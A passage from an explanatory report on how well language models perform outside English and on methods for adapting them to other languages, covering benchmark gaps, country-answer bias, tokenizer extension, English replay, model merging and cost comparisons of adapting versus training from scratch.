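| German | 97.7 | 97.0 | 94.3 |
| Japanese | 96.9 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| Hindi | 96.8 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Bengali | 95.7 | 95.4 | 90.4 |
| Swahili | 89.8 | 91.1 | 78.3 |
| Yoruba | 80.3 | 79.7 | 52.7 |

For the larger languages, the gap on this exam had nearly closed by 2025. Model size still mattered. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, was close behind the others in Spanish but far behind them in Yoruba.

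Percentages of an English score understate the gap because they hide the increase in errors. If Sonnet 4.5 scored 90 percent in English, it would score about 87 percent in Japanese and 72 percent in Yoruba. Out of every hundred answers, it would get 10 wrong in English, 13 in Japanese and 28 in Yoruba. The percentages also include what a model could earn by guessing, which is 25 percent on a test with four options. If Haiku 4.5 also scored 90 percent in English, its Yoruba score would be 47 percent, only about a third of the way from guessing to its English score.

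OpenAI's results from the same year show that little room for improvement was left. *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator, compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with OpenAI's earlier o3 model on translations of MMLU. GPT-5 was slightly worse in Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish, equal in Brazilian Portuguese, and slightly better in Bengali, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Swahili and Yoruba.

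Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives averages instead of results by language. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0 percent on Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages for which professional annotators checked and corrected translations. An average over so many languages can hide a bad result in one, since a language 20 points behind the rest lowers the average by less than half a point.

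Scores this high also leave little room to measure differences. The previous model, Fable 5, got 93.6 percent, so the new one gained 0.4 points. In June, Anthropic reported 93.2 percent for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Two runs of the same underlying model therefore differed by as much as the two generations did. Some of MMLU's official answers are also wrong, so the practical ceiling is below 100 percent. Once English reaches that ceiling, other languages catch up on this exam even if they would still lag behind on a harder one.

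Google reported Gemini 3's results on Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages. In *Checking in on multilingual large language models*, the blogger multiplex considers Global PIQA a more rigorous choice than a translation of MMLU.

### Languages with little text

The gap has been widest in languages with little written material online. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports tests of its models in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. On one set of about 500 questions per language, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3 percent in English, 62.1 in Swahili, 27.3 in Yoruba and 6.1 in Amharic. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 93.9 in English and 42.7 in Amharic. The gap between those two languages fell quickly, from 74 points to 51, but the model was still of little use to someone who reads only Amharic.

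Fable 5.1's average of 94.0 percent on Global MMLU suggests that the gap has shrunk a good deal since then. Nine of the benchmark's 42 languages are African. If all nine were still 20 percent below English, as Yoruba was for Sonnet 4.5, the other 33 would have to average 98 percent, which is implausibly high for this exam. Most of the nine must therefore be closer to English than that, although one or two could still be far behind.

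The average covers only the languages in the test. Global MMLU does not include Latvian or Giriama, a language of the Kenyan coast. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) covers both, and attributes researchers' continued focus on a few widely spoken languages to the shortage of good multilingual tests. Tests are usually written for languages that already have some research and text, so published averages probably overstate how well models handle the thousands of languages without a test.

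*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) traces the gap to shortages of data and resources and to broader inequalities between countries. It also notes that speakers of these languages face higher costs. One reason is that their sentences usually take more tokens, so a user who pays by the token pays more for an answer that is more likely to be wrong.

### Exams written in the country

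Correcting the translations does not change what the questions are about. As Takase and Honda note, MMLU includes questions on American history and law, and developers generally write reasoning tests in English first. A model trained mostly on English has an advantage on such questions in any language. Learning more about the US Supreme Court could raise its score on the Yoruba version without improving its Yoruba.

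INCLUDE avoids this by taking its questions from regional school and professional exams in 44 languages, in their original wording. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 averaged 90.5 percent on INCLUDE and 93.2 percent on Global MMLU. Its error rate was therefore about 40 percent higher on INCLUDE (9.5 percent against 6.8 percent).

The difference of 2.7 points doesn't reliably measure the gap in local knowledge, because the two tests cover different languages and their questions may differ in difficulty. A regional exam can also include chemistry or algebra, which are general skills, so the score on purely local questions could be lower than 90.5. Even so, a model that had learned only about the United States could not have scored this high, which suggests that today's best models have some local knowledge as well as fluency in other languages.

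MILU is a test in ten Indian languages and English, with questions rooted in Indian culture. Anthropic reports scores of 93.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 92.9 percent for Fable 5, averaged over five runs, so this test is also close to saturated.

Exams tend to test local facts that schools teach and textbooks repeat. A model could do very well on INCLUDE without having learned a municipal rule on rental deposits, which may appear on only two or three web pages. The evidence on leading models is therefore good for well-documented local facts but thin for the rest, including much of what a tenant or a small business would ask about. National law exams come closer to covering such questions.

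### Facts a model can state in one language but not another

Translated exams show a different problem, in which a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Japanese. On MMLU-ProX, which has the same questions in each language, Llama 3.1 scored 14.8 points lower in Japanese than in English, so this happened on at least 14.8 percent of the questions. The share is higher if the model also answered some questions correctly only in Japanese.

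Some of those failures are probably misreadings or bad translations, and some of the correct English answers were lucky guesses. In other cases, the model may have learned a fact from English text but be unable to retrieve it when asked in Japanese. Mor-Lan and colleagues note that other researchers have found this kind of retrieval difficult for multilingual models. This is somewhat surprising, because a fact stored in the shared middle layers should be available in every language. One possible explanation is that the early layers do not recognise a name in an unfamiliar script, so the model never retrieves the fact. A model that answers wrongly in Japanese may therefore still have the fact, and asking again in English may produce it.

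A model can also give another country's answer even when it has learned the correct local one. Mor-Lan and colleagues tested this with 44 questions whose answers vary by country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. They had the questions translated into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 places, 2,156 in all. They then asked 32 models the questions without naming any country, so the language was the only clue to which country was meant.

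Some local answers happen to match the American one. The drinking age in Indonesia, for example, is 21, as in the United States. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore measured bias as

bias = share of responses containing the US answer − share of local answers that match it

In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer 50 percent of the time on average, while only 26 percent of the correct local answers matched the American one. The difference, 0.24, is the average bias, which ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 92 percent of a sample of 80.

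In 17.5 percent of responses, the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one without being asked. In 6.5 percent, it gave only the American answer. Most of this bias therefore did not come from a lack of local knowledge. The American-only responses are more harmful. They are also harder to interpret, because a model that had not learned the Indonesian rule would give the same answer as one that had learned it but treated the user as American. Distinguishing the two requires a second question that names the country.

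Post-training seems to make the American bias worse. Models tuned to follow instructions had a much stronger bias than the base models they came from, although the base models had already learned most of their facts in pretraining. Training on more local text would therefore not necessarily remove the bias, since the tuning affects which facts a model gives. Naming the country in the question removes the ambiguity, but people rarely do so when they ask about where they live.

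## Continued pretraining on local-language text: method and results

When a model lacks a language or facts about a country, developers usually continue its pretraining on local text. In *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Khan, Saidani and colleagues (2025) list projects that used from 340 million tokens for Galician to 600 billion or more for Arabic. Khan's team adapted models to Québec French with only 86 million.

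### Choosing a model to start from

The obvious model to train further is the one that already handles the language best. To find it for Chichewa, a language of Malawi with few tests of its own, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, had three models translate 1,250 English sentences into Chichewa and back, then compared the results with the originals. On chrF++, a measure of text overlap that runs to 100, Google's Gemma 3 scored 34, Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 20 and Llama 3.1 scored 16, so they chose Gemma. The check is easy to run because it needs no Chichewa test, but a model that copied the English sentences unchanged would score 100.

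The best model before adaptation is not always the best one afterwards. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two 8-billion-parameter models to Estonian with the same mixture of text. Before adaptation, Apertus, the multilingual Swiss model, averaged 63.6 on eight Estonian tests, while Llama 3.1 averaged 54.0. Afterwards, Llama was slightly ahead, with 69.5 against 68.0. Estonian speakers who compared answers from the finished assistants also preferred the Llama version. Llama had been stronger in English, so it may have had more general skill to apply once its Estonian improved.

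### Giving the language its own tokens

A tokenizer built from English text has one token for "book" but may split the Arabic word for it, *kitab*, into four, one for each letter in Arabic script. Gosal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bilingual Adaptation of Monolingual Foundation Models*, found that Llama 2's tokenizer used an average of 1.86 tokens per English word and 5.06 per Arabic word. An Arabic word therefore took about 2.7 times as much computation to process. Arabic text also fills more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once.

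Gosal and colleagues doubled the vocabulary to 64,000 by adding frequent Arabic tokens, which cut Arabic to 1.41 tokens per word and left English almost unchanged. The main benefit was less computation. When they trained on the same documents with each tokenizer, the original gave a slightly lower Arabic loss but used about 3.5 times as many Arabic tokens. With equal numbers of tokens, the extended tokenizer was about 2 percent better. Newer models need less extension. Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, and adding 20 percent brought it close to a tokenizer designed for Arabic and English.

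How developers choose the new tokens matters too. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compares two ways to add Estonian tokens to Llama 3's tokenizer. The simpler way is to copy them from a separately built Estonian tokenizer, and the other is to resume byte pair encoding on Estonian text from where Llama 3's tokenizer stopped. Resuming with 10 million characters of sample text encoded Estonian in fewer tokens than copying did with 10 billion characters. More of the copied tokens were also rare in real text, so the model had fewer chances to learn them.

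Each new token needs its own vector in the embedding matrix. One common method, which *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes for encoders, starts with the average of the vectors for the pieces the old tokenizer would have split the token into. The vector for *kitab* would start as the average of the vectors for its four Arabic letters. Gosal and colleagues instead took vectors from Jais, an Arabic and English model. They used 21,377 tokens shared by both vocabularies to work out how to convert Jais's vectors into Llama 2's, and then converted the vectors for the new Arabic tokens.

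They next trained only the embeddings for 15 billion tokens, which lowered the Arabic loss by up to 2 percent. However, *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) cites earlier work in which elaborate methods that rely on a second model did worse than simple averaging for languages with little text.

### How much English to replay

Gosal and colleagues also tested how much English text Llama 2 needed to avoid forgetting. They kept the Arabic training text at 14 billion tokens and varied the amount of English. These are the held-out losses at the highest learning rate they tried.

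| English share of the mixture | Total tokens | English loss | Arabic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 1.547 | 2.95 |
| 10 percent | 15.6 billion | 1.546 | 2.28 |
| 25 percent | 18.7 billion | 1.523 | 2.24 |
| 50 percent | 28 billion | 1.509 | 2.21 |

An English share of one tenth was enough to keep the English loss unchanged. More English lowered the Arabic loss further, a sign of cross-lingual transfer, but raising the share from a tenth to a half nearly doubled the computation for a 3 percent improvement in Arabic. Llama 3 needed more replay. For its 8-billion-parameter version, Gosal and colleagues used equal parts of English and Arabic, and included textbooks, mathematics, code and reasoning problems in the English half.

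Dorkin and colleagues went further, training on a mixture of 35.7 billion tokens that was only 24 percent Estonian. Mathematics made up 27 percent, web documents with added instructions 21 percent, English prose 19 percent and code 9 percent. A version of Llama they trained on the Estonian text alone averaged 64.1 on the Estonian tests, 5.4 points below the version trained on the full mixture. Llama's English average fell from 76.9 to 67.0 after training on Estonian alone, but only to 75.4 after training on the mixture.

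The full mixture had about four times as many tokens and contained much besides English, so the comparison does not show that English replay caused the difference. When Estonian speakers compared answers from the two versions, they showed no significant overall preference. The Estonian-only model was better at translating from English into Estonian but much worse in the other direction.

### What happens when developers leave out English

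Leaving out English can hurt a model's performance on tasks in the new language even when it predicts text in that language well. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque, once alone and once with English as a fifth of the text. The two versions predicted Basque about equally well, as perplexity (held-out loss on a different scale) fell from 23.64 to 3.35 with English and to 3.58 without it. On four Basque multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 26 percent, average accuracy rose from 27.4 to 34.1 percent with English but only to 28.9 percent without it.

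The missing ability was in-context learning, or working out a task from a few examples in the prompt. Elhady and colleagues tested it with puzzles that contain no words. One gives the examples "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", then a new list of three numbers, and the model has to infer that it should pick the largest. Llama 2 solved 44.7 percent of these puzzles before the Basque training. When the training data included no English, its score fell almost to zero within the first few of 10,000 training steps and recovered only to 20.1 percent. When the data included English, it finished at 43.4 percent. The two versions' accuracy on the Basque tests did not diverge until thousands of steps later, so a developer who watched only those scores would have missed the damage when it happened.

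The researchers then measured how far the model's parameters had moved from their original values. The version without English had moved seven times as far as the version with English after 100 steps, and 15 times as far after 1,000. It moved farther in its first ten steps than the version with English did in the whole run.

To test whether this shift caused the damage, they kept only 8 percent of the parameter change from each step of Basque-only training. The model scored 34.9 percent on the Basque tests and 42.7 percent on the puzzles, about as well as the version trained with English. This is good evidence that the large shift causes the damage and that English helps by preventing the shift. Using English for only the first tenth of training worked about as well as using it throughout.

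A small parameter shift is not enough by itself, though. Elhady and colleagues also tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The parameters shifted even less than when English was included in training, and the model kept most of its in-context learning, but it scored only 28.0 percent on the Basque tests. Including English also protected the model only partly in other languages. The puzzle score still fell to 32.6 percent after training on Arabic with English, and to 30.8 percent after training on Indonesian with English.

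The effect was much smaller in a newer model, Llama 3.1, which scored 55.8 percent on the Basque tests after training with English and 54.8 percent without. Its puzzle scores also barely differed. Elhady and colleagues think this is because Llama 3.1 already predicted Basque fairly well, so training on the new text disrupted it less. English replay therefore seems most important when a model starts with very little ability in the language.

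### The learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of the original pretraining and must raise it again for the new text. Gosal and colleagues tried Llama 2's original peak rate, half of it and a quarter of it, with 10 percent English in the training data. The Arabic loss was 2.28 at the full rate, 2.37 at half and 2.60 at a quarter, while the English loss varied by no more than 0.01. Llama 3 needed a rate as low as the quarter setting to train stably, so a rate that works for one model may be wrong for its successor.

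Lowering the learning rate does not substitute for replay. When Elhady and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth of its value in their Basque-only training, the model's in-context learning ability still fell substantially, and it learned much less Basque.

### Turning the result back into an assistant

Developers usually continue pretraining a base model, so they must then repeat the post-training, often with few examples in the target language. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2025) machine-translated 518,000 English instructions and answers into Basque. A native speaker then judged each model's answers to 100 Basque requests.

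Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 answered 6 of the 100 requests correctly in Basque. The base model answered 14 after tuning on the translated instructions, and 23 when it had continued pretraining on Basque before the same tuning. Further training on translated pairs of better and worse answers raised this to 30, though with only 100 requests that last gain could be due to chance. Meta's assistant answered 91 of the same requests correctly in English, so the adapted model was still far from what English speakers already had.

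Dorkin and colleagues found a cheap way to recover more of the original assistant's abilities. They subtracted the parameters of Meta's base model from those of its assistant version, which leaves the changes that Meta's post-training made. They then added half of these changes to their own tuned Estonian model:

merged model = Estonian model + 0.5 × (Meta's assistant − Meta's base model)

Without further training, this raised the average on Estonian tests from 57.6 to 63.9 and the English average from 63.3 to 66.5. The gain in Estonian is surprising because Meta's assistant scored only 51.0 in Estonian, compared with 68.8 in English. One explanation in the paper is that the added changes carry ways of following instructions and reasoning that do not depend on language.

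Merging can also restore the effects of safety training. After Zamir and colleagues adapted and tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for Chichewa, its score on ToxiGen, an English test concerning toxic statements, fell from 81.5 to 42.5. Merging raised it to 77.6. A developer who skips merging could release a fluent but less safe model, and even the restored score is weak evidence of safety in Chichewa.

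### Gains in five languages

The table gives average scores before and after adaptation. Each project used different tests, so the scores are not comparable between languages.

| Language | Starting model | Tokens in the mixture | Local-language share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35.7 billion | 24% | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Basque | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.8 billion, used four times | about 80% | 48.8 | 61.2 |
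| Korean | Llama 3, 70 billion | 194 billion | about 90% | 54.5 | 64.7 |
| Chichewa | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 433 million, used four times | 67%, half of it translated | 40.0 | 51.8 |
| Chichewa | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 433 million, used four times | 67%, half of it translated | 50.7 | 57.3 |
| Māori | Gemma 3, 4 billion | 745 million, used four times | 67%, half of it translated | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| Māori | Gemma 3, 12 billion | 745 million, used four times | 67%, half of it translated | 44.9 | 51.8 |

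Corral and colleagues achieved their 12.5-point gain in Basque with very little additional training. Their corpus had 521 million words (the abstract says around 600 million). Including repeats and English text, the model processed 7.2 billion tokens, about 0.05 percent of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.1 originally. Its average English score fell by only 2 points.

The largest gain was in Basque grammar, where test accuracy rose from 60.5 to 89.2 percent. Accuracy on Basque trivia rose from 44.5 to 56.2 percent, on questions from public service exams from 45.7 to 52.5, and on a translated sample of MMLU from 48.5 to 53.3. The small adapted model still lacked the general skills and knowledge of a much larger one. Meta's unadapted 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a higher overall average, 66.0, and was far ahead on reading comprehension and the public service exams, although it scored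 only 67.9 percent on grammar.

The Estonian model improved at both language and facts. The merged Estonian assistant scored 83.1 percent on grammar, compared with 65.7 for Meta's assistant, and 63.3 percent on national exams, compared with 50.0. On trivia it scored 42.9 percent, up from 28.9, but still got more than half the questions wrong. The trivia questions were originally in Estonian, but Dorkin and colleagues had no established test of Estonian cultural knowledge, so the trivia result is encouraging but indirect evidence about local knowledge.

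The Korean result is harder to interpret. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025) describes Llama-3-Motif, which the company Moreh trained on nine parts Korean to one part English. Moreh also enlarged the model from 70 to 102 billion parameters, so some of the ten-point gain on KMMLU, a collection of Korean exam questions, may come from size. The starting score is for Meta's tuned assistant and comes from another group's tests. Moreh gives no English scores after training, so it is unclear whether one part English was enough to prevent forgetting. Alibaba's Qwen2, with 72 billion parameters and no special Korean training, scored 64.1 on the same exams, almost as high as Llama-3-Motif.

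The Chichewa and Māori averages probably overstate the gain in knowledge. Most of the tests were machine-translated from English, which may favour a model trained partly on machine-translated text. On a professionally translated short version of Global MMLU, the four adapted models in the table gained 3.8 to 6.5 points, compared with average gains of 6.6 to 11.9 points across all tests. The 12-billion-parameter Māori model's arithmetic score fell from 58 to 52 percent, although chance could explain the drop.

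### Which mixtures help which languages

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining*, compared mixtures more systematically. They trained three models on three groups of languages with four text mixtures, making 36 configurations. The mixtures contained either single-language documents or sentences paired with their translations, each with or without program code. The third model, Viking, comes from a Finnish-led project and had been trained mainly on Nordic languages, English and code. The next table shows the percentage of news texts whose topic each model identified correctly. Guessing among the seven topics would give 14 percent.

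| Model | Amount of text available in the language | Before | After single-language documents | After translation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | High | 76.6 | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | Medium | 65.9 | 52.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Low | 56.9 | 52.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama 2 | High | 37.8 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 2 | Medium | 20.6 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 | Low | 17.4 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| Viking | High | 34.8 | 26.0 | 36.6 |
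| Viking | Medium | 23.9 | 24.0 | 29.7 |
| Viking | Low | 17.6 | 21.3 | 29.3 |

Continued pretraining nearly always made the models worse in Chinese and German, the high-resource languages. The models improved more often in languages with little text, especially with translation pairs. But Llama 2 and Viking scored close to chance in these languages before this training, so even a large percentage gain could leave them unreliable.

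Training on translation pairs had a serious side effect. When asked to translate into Chinese, a model trained this way would give the Chinese sentence and then continue in Marathi. For translation from the high-resource languages into English, Llama 3.1's BLEU score was 28.0 before training, 25.5 after training on single-language documents and 7.5 after training on translation pairs. Developers might therefore choose translation pairs for a classifier but should be wary of using them for an assistant, at least in this format.

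Adding code to the single-language documents improved topic accuracy. Llama 2's score in high-resource languages rose from 31.9 to 42.5 percent, above its starting score, and Viking's in low-resource languages rose from 21.3 to 28.7 percent. Llama 3.1 recovered most of its loss in medium-resource languages, reaching 62.8 percent. The mixtures with code had 50 percent more tokens, so some of the benefit may come from additional training.

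Llama 3.1 also got worse at languages that were related to the ones it was being trained on but not included in the training. Average accuracy in these languages fell in all 12 of its configurations, by 4 to 44 percent of the starting score. An earlier study had sorted languages by whether training on them helps with related languages, mainly with the language itself, or with neither, but those labels predicted the outcome in only 3 of the 36 configurations. After adapting a model to one language, a country with several should therefore test it in all of them.

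Each group of about five languages shared roughly 100 million tokens of training text, far less per language than the Basque or Estonian projects used. The topic test also gave the models three examples in the prompt, so some of the losses may reflect damaged in-context learning rather than poorer knowledge of the language. The study is better evidence about the risks of small training runs than about what larger ones can achieve.

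### When there is too little local text

Developers with little text can train on it more than once, but the benefit may be small. Dorkin and colleagues found that a second pass through their Estonian corpus improved test scores only marginally, and Estonian speakers saw no improvement. They suggest looking for better or more varied text instead.

Zamir and colleagues tried to create more text in Chichewa and Māori. They had a large language model clean and rewrite the available web pages, and they machine-translated English educational pages into each language. They then tested how much each part of the mixture improved the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model. Raw Chichewa text raised the average score from 40.0 to 48.8, rewriting that text raised it to 49.4, adding English raised it to 49.6, and adding the translated pages raised it to 51.8. Raw Chichewa text therefore provided about three-quarters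 of the gain, although each later step also increased or changed the training text.

Translated pages can teach a model to discuss photosynthesis in Chichewa, but they contain only what was in the English originals. Synthetic text therefore helps more when a model lacks training in the language than when it lacks local knowledge.

Very small corpora give less dependable results. Khan and colleagues used LoRA, without replay, to adapt three models to Québec French. They report better scores on dialect tests and little loss in standard French, but the gains depended heavily on what was in the corpus. CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, scored the same or slightly lower on at least three of the four dialect tests after three passes through the text.

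For languages with fewer than about 5 million words online, Zamir and colleagues consider adaptation infeasible and recommend translation instead. They built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and used it to translate test questions into English before giving them to OpenAI's models. Accuracy was 11.5 to 14.6 points higher than when the questions were asked directly in Inuktitut, but still well below the models' scores on the original English questions.

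## Adapting or starting from scratch: the controlled experiments

The previous section compared each adapted model with its original version. The adapted Estonian Llama is clearly better than the original, but its scores don't show how well a model trained from scratch on the same Estonian text would have done. A few research teams have trained both kinds of model and compared them.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

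Ideally, the two models in a controlled experiment differ only in their starting parameters. One starts from random numbers and the other from an already trained model with the same architecture and size. Both then train on the same text in the target language. Because the models are the same size, training them on the same number of tokens takes the same amount of computation. Researchers can compare the losses after that training, or count how many tokens each model needs to reach the same loss.

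A controlled comparison must train the adapted model and the from-scratch model on the same text, because text quality can greatly affect test scores. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on a family of Portuguese models, compares 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 46 billion tokens from different parts of the same Portuguese collection. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the model trained on the less educational web pages scored 25.6 percent, about what guessing would give. The model trained on equal parts of educational pages and synthetic text scored 34.4 percent. If an adapted model and a from-scratch model used different text, a gap of that size could come from the text alone.

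The learning rate and the tokenizer are also harder to equalise. The best learning rate for random parameters may be too high for a model that has already been trained, so using one rate for both can put either at a disadvantage. A developer who starts from scratch can also design a tokenizer for the language. The Tucano 2 tokenizer uses 1.51 tokens per Portuguese word, compared with 1.93 for Qwen 3's. *Tucano 2 Cool* estimates that this difference would cut the computation for a large training run by about 30 percent. The model trained from scratch loses this advantage if an experiment gives both models the base model's tokenizer.

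Researchers must also decide whether to count the cost of the base model, because this can change whether adapting a model is cheaper than training one from scratch. A ministry that downloads Meta's Llama pays only for the further training, while one that has to build its own base model pays for both stages.

### English to Chinese at forty sizes

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) reported the first large test in *Breaking Language Barriers*. They trained English models at 40 sizes, from 50 million to 5.5 billion parameters, all with Llama 2's architecture. At each size, they then trained two Chinese models, one starting from random parameters and the other from the English model's parameters. Every run used the same learning-rate schedule and 20 tokens per parameter, or 110 billion tokens for the largest model.

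The adapted models had a lower loss on Chinese than the from-scratch models throughout training and needed 25 to 50 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss. At 5.5 billion parameters, the adapted model needed 70 billion tokens to reach the loss that the from-scratch model reached after 110 billion, or 36 percent fewer. The percentage reduction in tokens was largest early in each run and then shrank.

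Zheng and colleagues also took the lowest loss that any model size achieved with a given amount of computation, and fitted a curve for each method:

from scratch: loss = 33.699 × C^−0.0579

adapted: loss = 31.959 × C^−0.0575

C is the number of operations used for the Chinese training. With 10²¹ operations, the adapted model's loss is 1.98 and the from-scratch model's is 2.05. Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so the from-scratch model would need 1.79 × 10²¹ operations to reach 1.98. Adaptation therefore takes about 44 percent less computation. With 10²⁰ operations the reduction is 45 percent, so it hardly depends on scale within the range tested.

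These figures are for models that trained only on Chinese and lost much of their English. At 1.4 billion parameters, the English loss rose from 2.40 to 3.68. When the researchers replayed English as 1 to 80 percent of the text, the Chinese loss ended up depending only on the computation used for Chinese. Replay therefore did not interfere with learning Chinese, and it produces a model that also works in English, but it requires extra computation. If English is a fifth of the text, the total is 1.25 times the computation used for Chinese, and the 44 percent saving falls to about 30 percent.

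The team then adapted one English model with 1.4 billion parameters to French, Russian and Chinese. French gained the most on standard tests, probably because it shares many words and much grammar with English. The team cautions that the text for each language may also have contained some English.

They advise developers with a fixed budget to adapt a larger model on less text than would be best when training from scratch. But their larger English models had also been trained on more English text, so some of the benefit they attribute to size may come from the longer training.

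### Counting the cost of the base model

The savings exclude the training of the English models. The 5.5-billion-parameter model had trained on 110 billion English tokens before its Chinese training. Adding the 70 billion Chinese tokens gives 180 billion, 64 percent more than the 110 billion needed from scratch. A developer who wants only a Chinese model and has no suitable base would therefore do better to start from scratch.

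Reusing one base model for several languages could reduce the total training needed. Here, training the base took 110 billion tokens and saved 40 billion on Chinese. If it saved as much on every language, the total saving would exceed 110 billion by the third. Several small countries could therefore gain by sharing the cost of a base model even if none would gain by building one alone.

### When training from scratch catches up

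Longpre and colleagues trained for longer and found that the adapted model's lead did not last. Their base models had trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages (the paper's main text gives a billion, apparently a misprint). English made up 5 percent of the training data, and each of the other languages they compared made up 1.4 percent, or about 14 billion tokens. They continued training these models on a single language and compared them with models of the same size trained on that language from scratch.

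At 2 billion parameters, the adapted model was better at first, but the from-scratch model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. *Fixing the Foundation* (Kudugunta, 2026), a dissertation by one of the researchers, lists the crossover point for each language.

| English | Japanese | Portuguese | German | Russian | Vietnamese | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
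| 144 | 145 | 148 | 160 | 189 | 234 | 239 | 283 |

The order is hard to explain, and the researchers don't offer a reason for it. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and had equal shares of the base model's training text, but their crossovers are 91 billion tokens apart. The loss curves for the adapted model and the model trained from scratch are close together near the crossover, so small changes in either could probably move it a long way. For a language not in the table, the crossover could fall anywhere in the range.

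The crossover comes later for larger models. The formula that the researchers fitted for the computation at which it occurs is

C = 1,113,708 × N^1.65

where N is the number of parameters. For 2 billion parameters this gives 2.47 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing by 6N gives 206 billion tokens, near the middle of the measured range. The figure in Kudugunta's dissertation shows a slightly different fit, 10,283,128 × N^1.54, which gives 181 billion. The caption below it pairs the larger constant with the exponent 1.65. That would put the crossover at 1.9 trillion tokens, far above anything the researchers measured, so it is almost certainly a misprint.

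For a model with 8 billion parameters, the two plausible formulas give about 510 and 380 billion tokens. These estimates are rough because they extend the fit beyond the model sizes shown in the figure. The adaptation projects described earlier used well short of either amount. Swallow's developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 210 billion Japanese tokens, and the Estonian project used fewer than 10 billion Estonian tokens. If the rule holds for their base models, both projects were right to adapt an existing model.

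Most languages have too little text to reach the crossover. The experiments used MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in 419 languages. After cleaning, it has 2.8 trillion tokens, but the median language has only 1.2 million. A developer would have to repeat that text 120,000 times to reach 144 billion tokens, and the formula doesn't account for repetition, so for nearly all of the world's languages, the choice is between adapting a model and training one on several languages together.

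This comparison also doesn't count the training of the base model. The base was trained on a trillion tokens, 3.5 to 7 times as many as a from-scratch model needed to catch up, so building such a base for one language would be wasteful. Longpre and colleagues add that the thresholds depend on the base model and the mixture of text it was trained on. Their base models were much more multilingual than Llama, and nobody has measured the crossover for a Llama model.

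### Why a head start can wear off

A well-trained model may learn more slowly from new text. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 training runs with small models. They pretrained the models on English web text for different lengths of time, then continued on program code or mathematics. This formula fitted the loss on the new text better than the alternatives they tried:

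loss = E + A × D₁^−α₁ × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original pretraining, and D₂ is the number in the continued training. E is the loss that would remain however long training lasted, and the other constants are positive numbers fitted to the data. Longer pretraining reduces the D₁ term, so the model starts the continued training with a lower loss. But it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so each new token lowers the loss by less.

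The formula implies a crossover, because the factors containing D₁ combine into D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ log D₂). When D₂ is small, this exponent is negative, so a longer-trained base gives a lower loss. When log D₂ reaches α₁/α₃, the exponent is zero and the length of pretraining makes no difference. Beyond that point, a longer-trained base gives a higher loss.

Liew and Kato saw the same pattern when they replayed original training text as a quarter of the new mix, and when they started from a base model whose learning rate had not yet been lowered. Neither a lack of replay nor the change in learning rate can therefore fully explain the pattern. They did not test a change of language, so the pattern is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation for the crossover in the multilingual experiments.

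### The Portuguese comparison

Both language experiments above relied mainly on loss, but Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) compared the two methods on tasks in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*. They started with TinyLlama, an English model with 1.1 billion parameters, after it had trained on a trillion tokens. They continued its pretraining on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web text and called the result Curió. They also trained the same architecture from scratch with two passes through the same text.

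They tested the models on Poeta, a set of 14 tasks in Portuguese. In the scores below, 0 is what guessing would give and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, one pass | 120 billion tokens of Portuguese | 11.7 |
| From scratch, two passes | 240 billion tokens of Portuguese | 14.9 |
| TinyLlama | 1 trillion tokens of English | 17.4 |
| TinyLlama, trained further in English | 2 trillion tokens of English | 20.9 |
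| Curió | 1 trillion tokens of English, then 120 billion of Portuguese | 27.1 |

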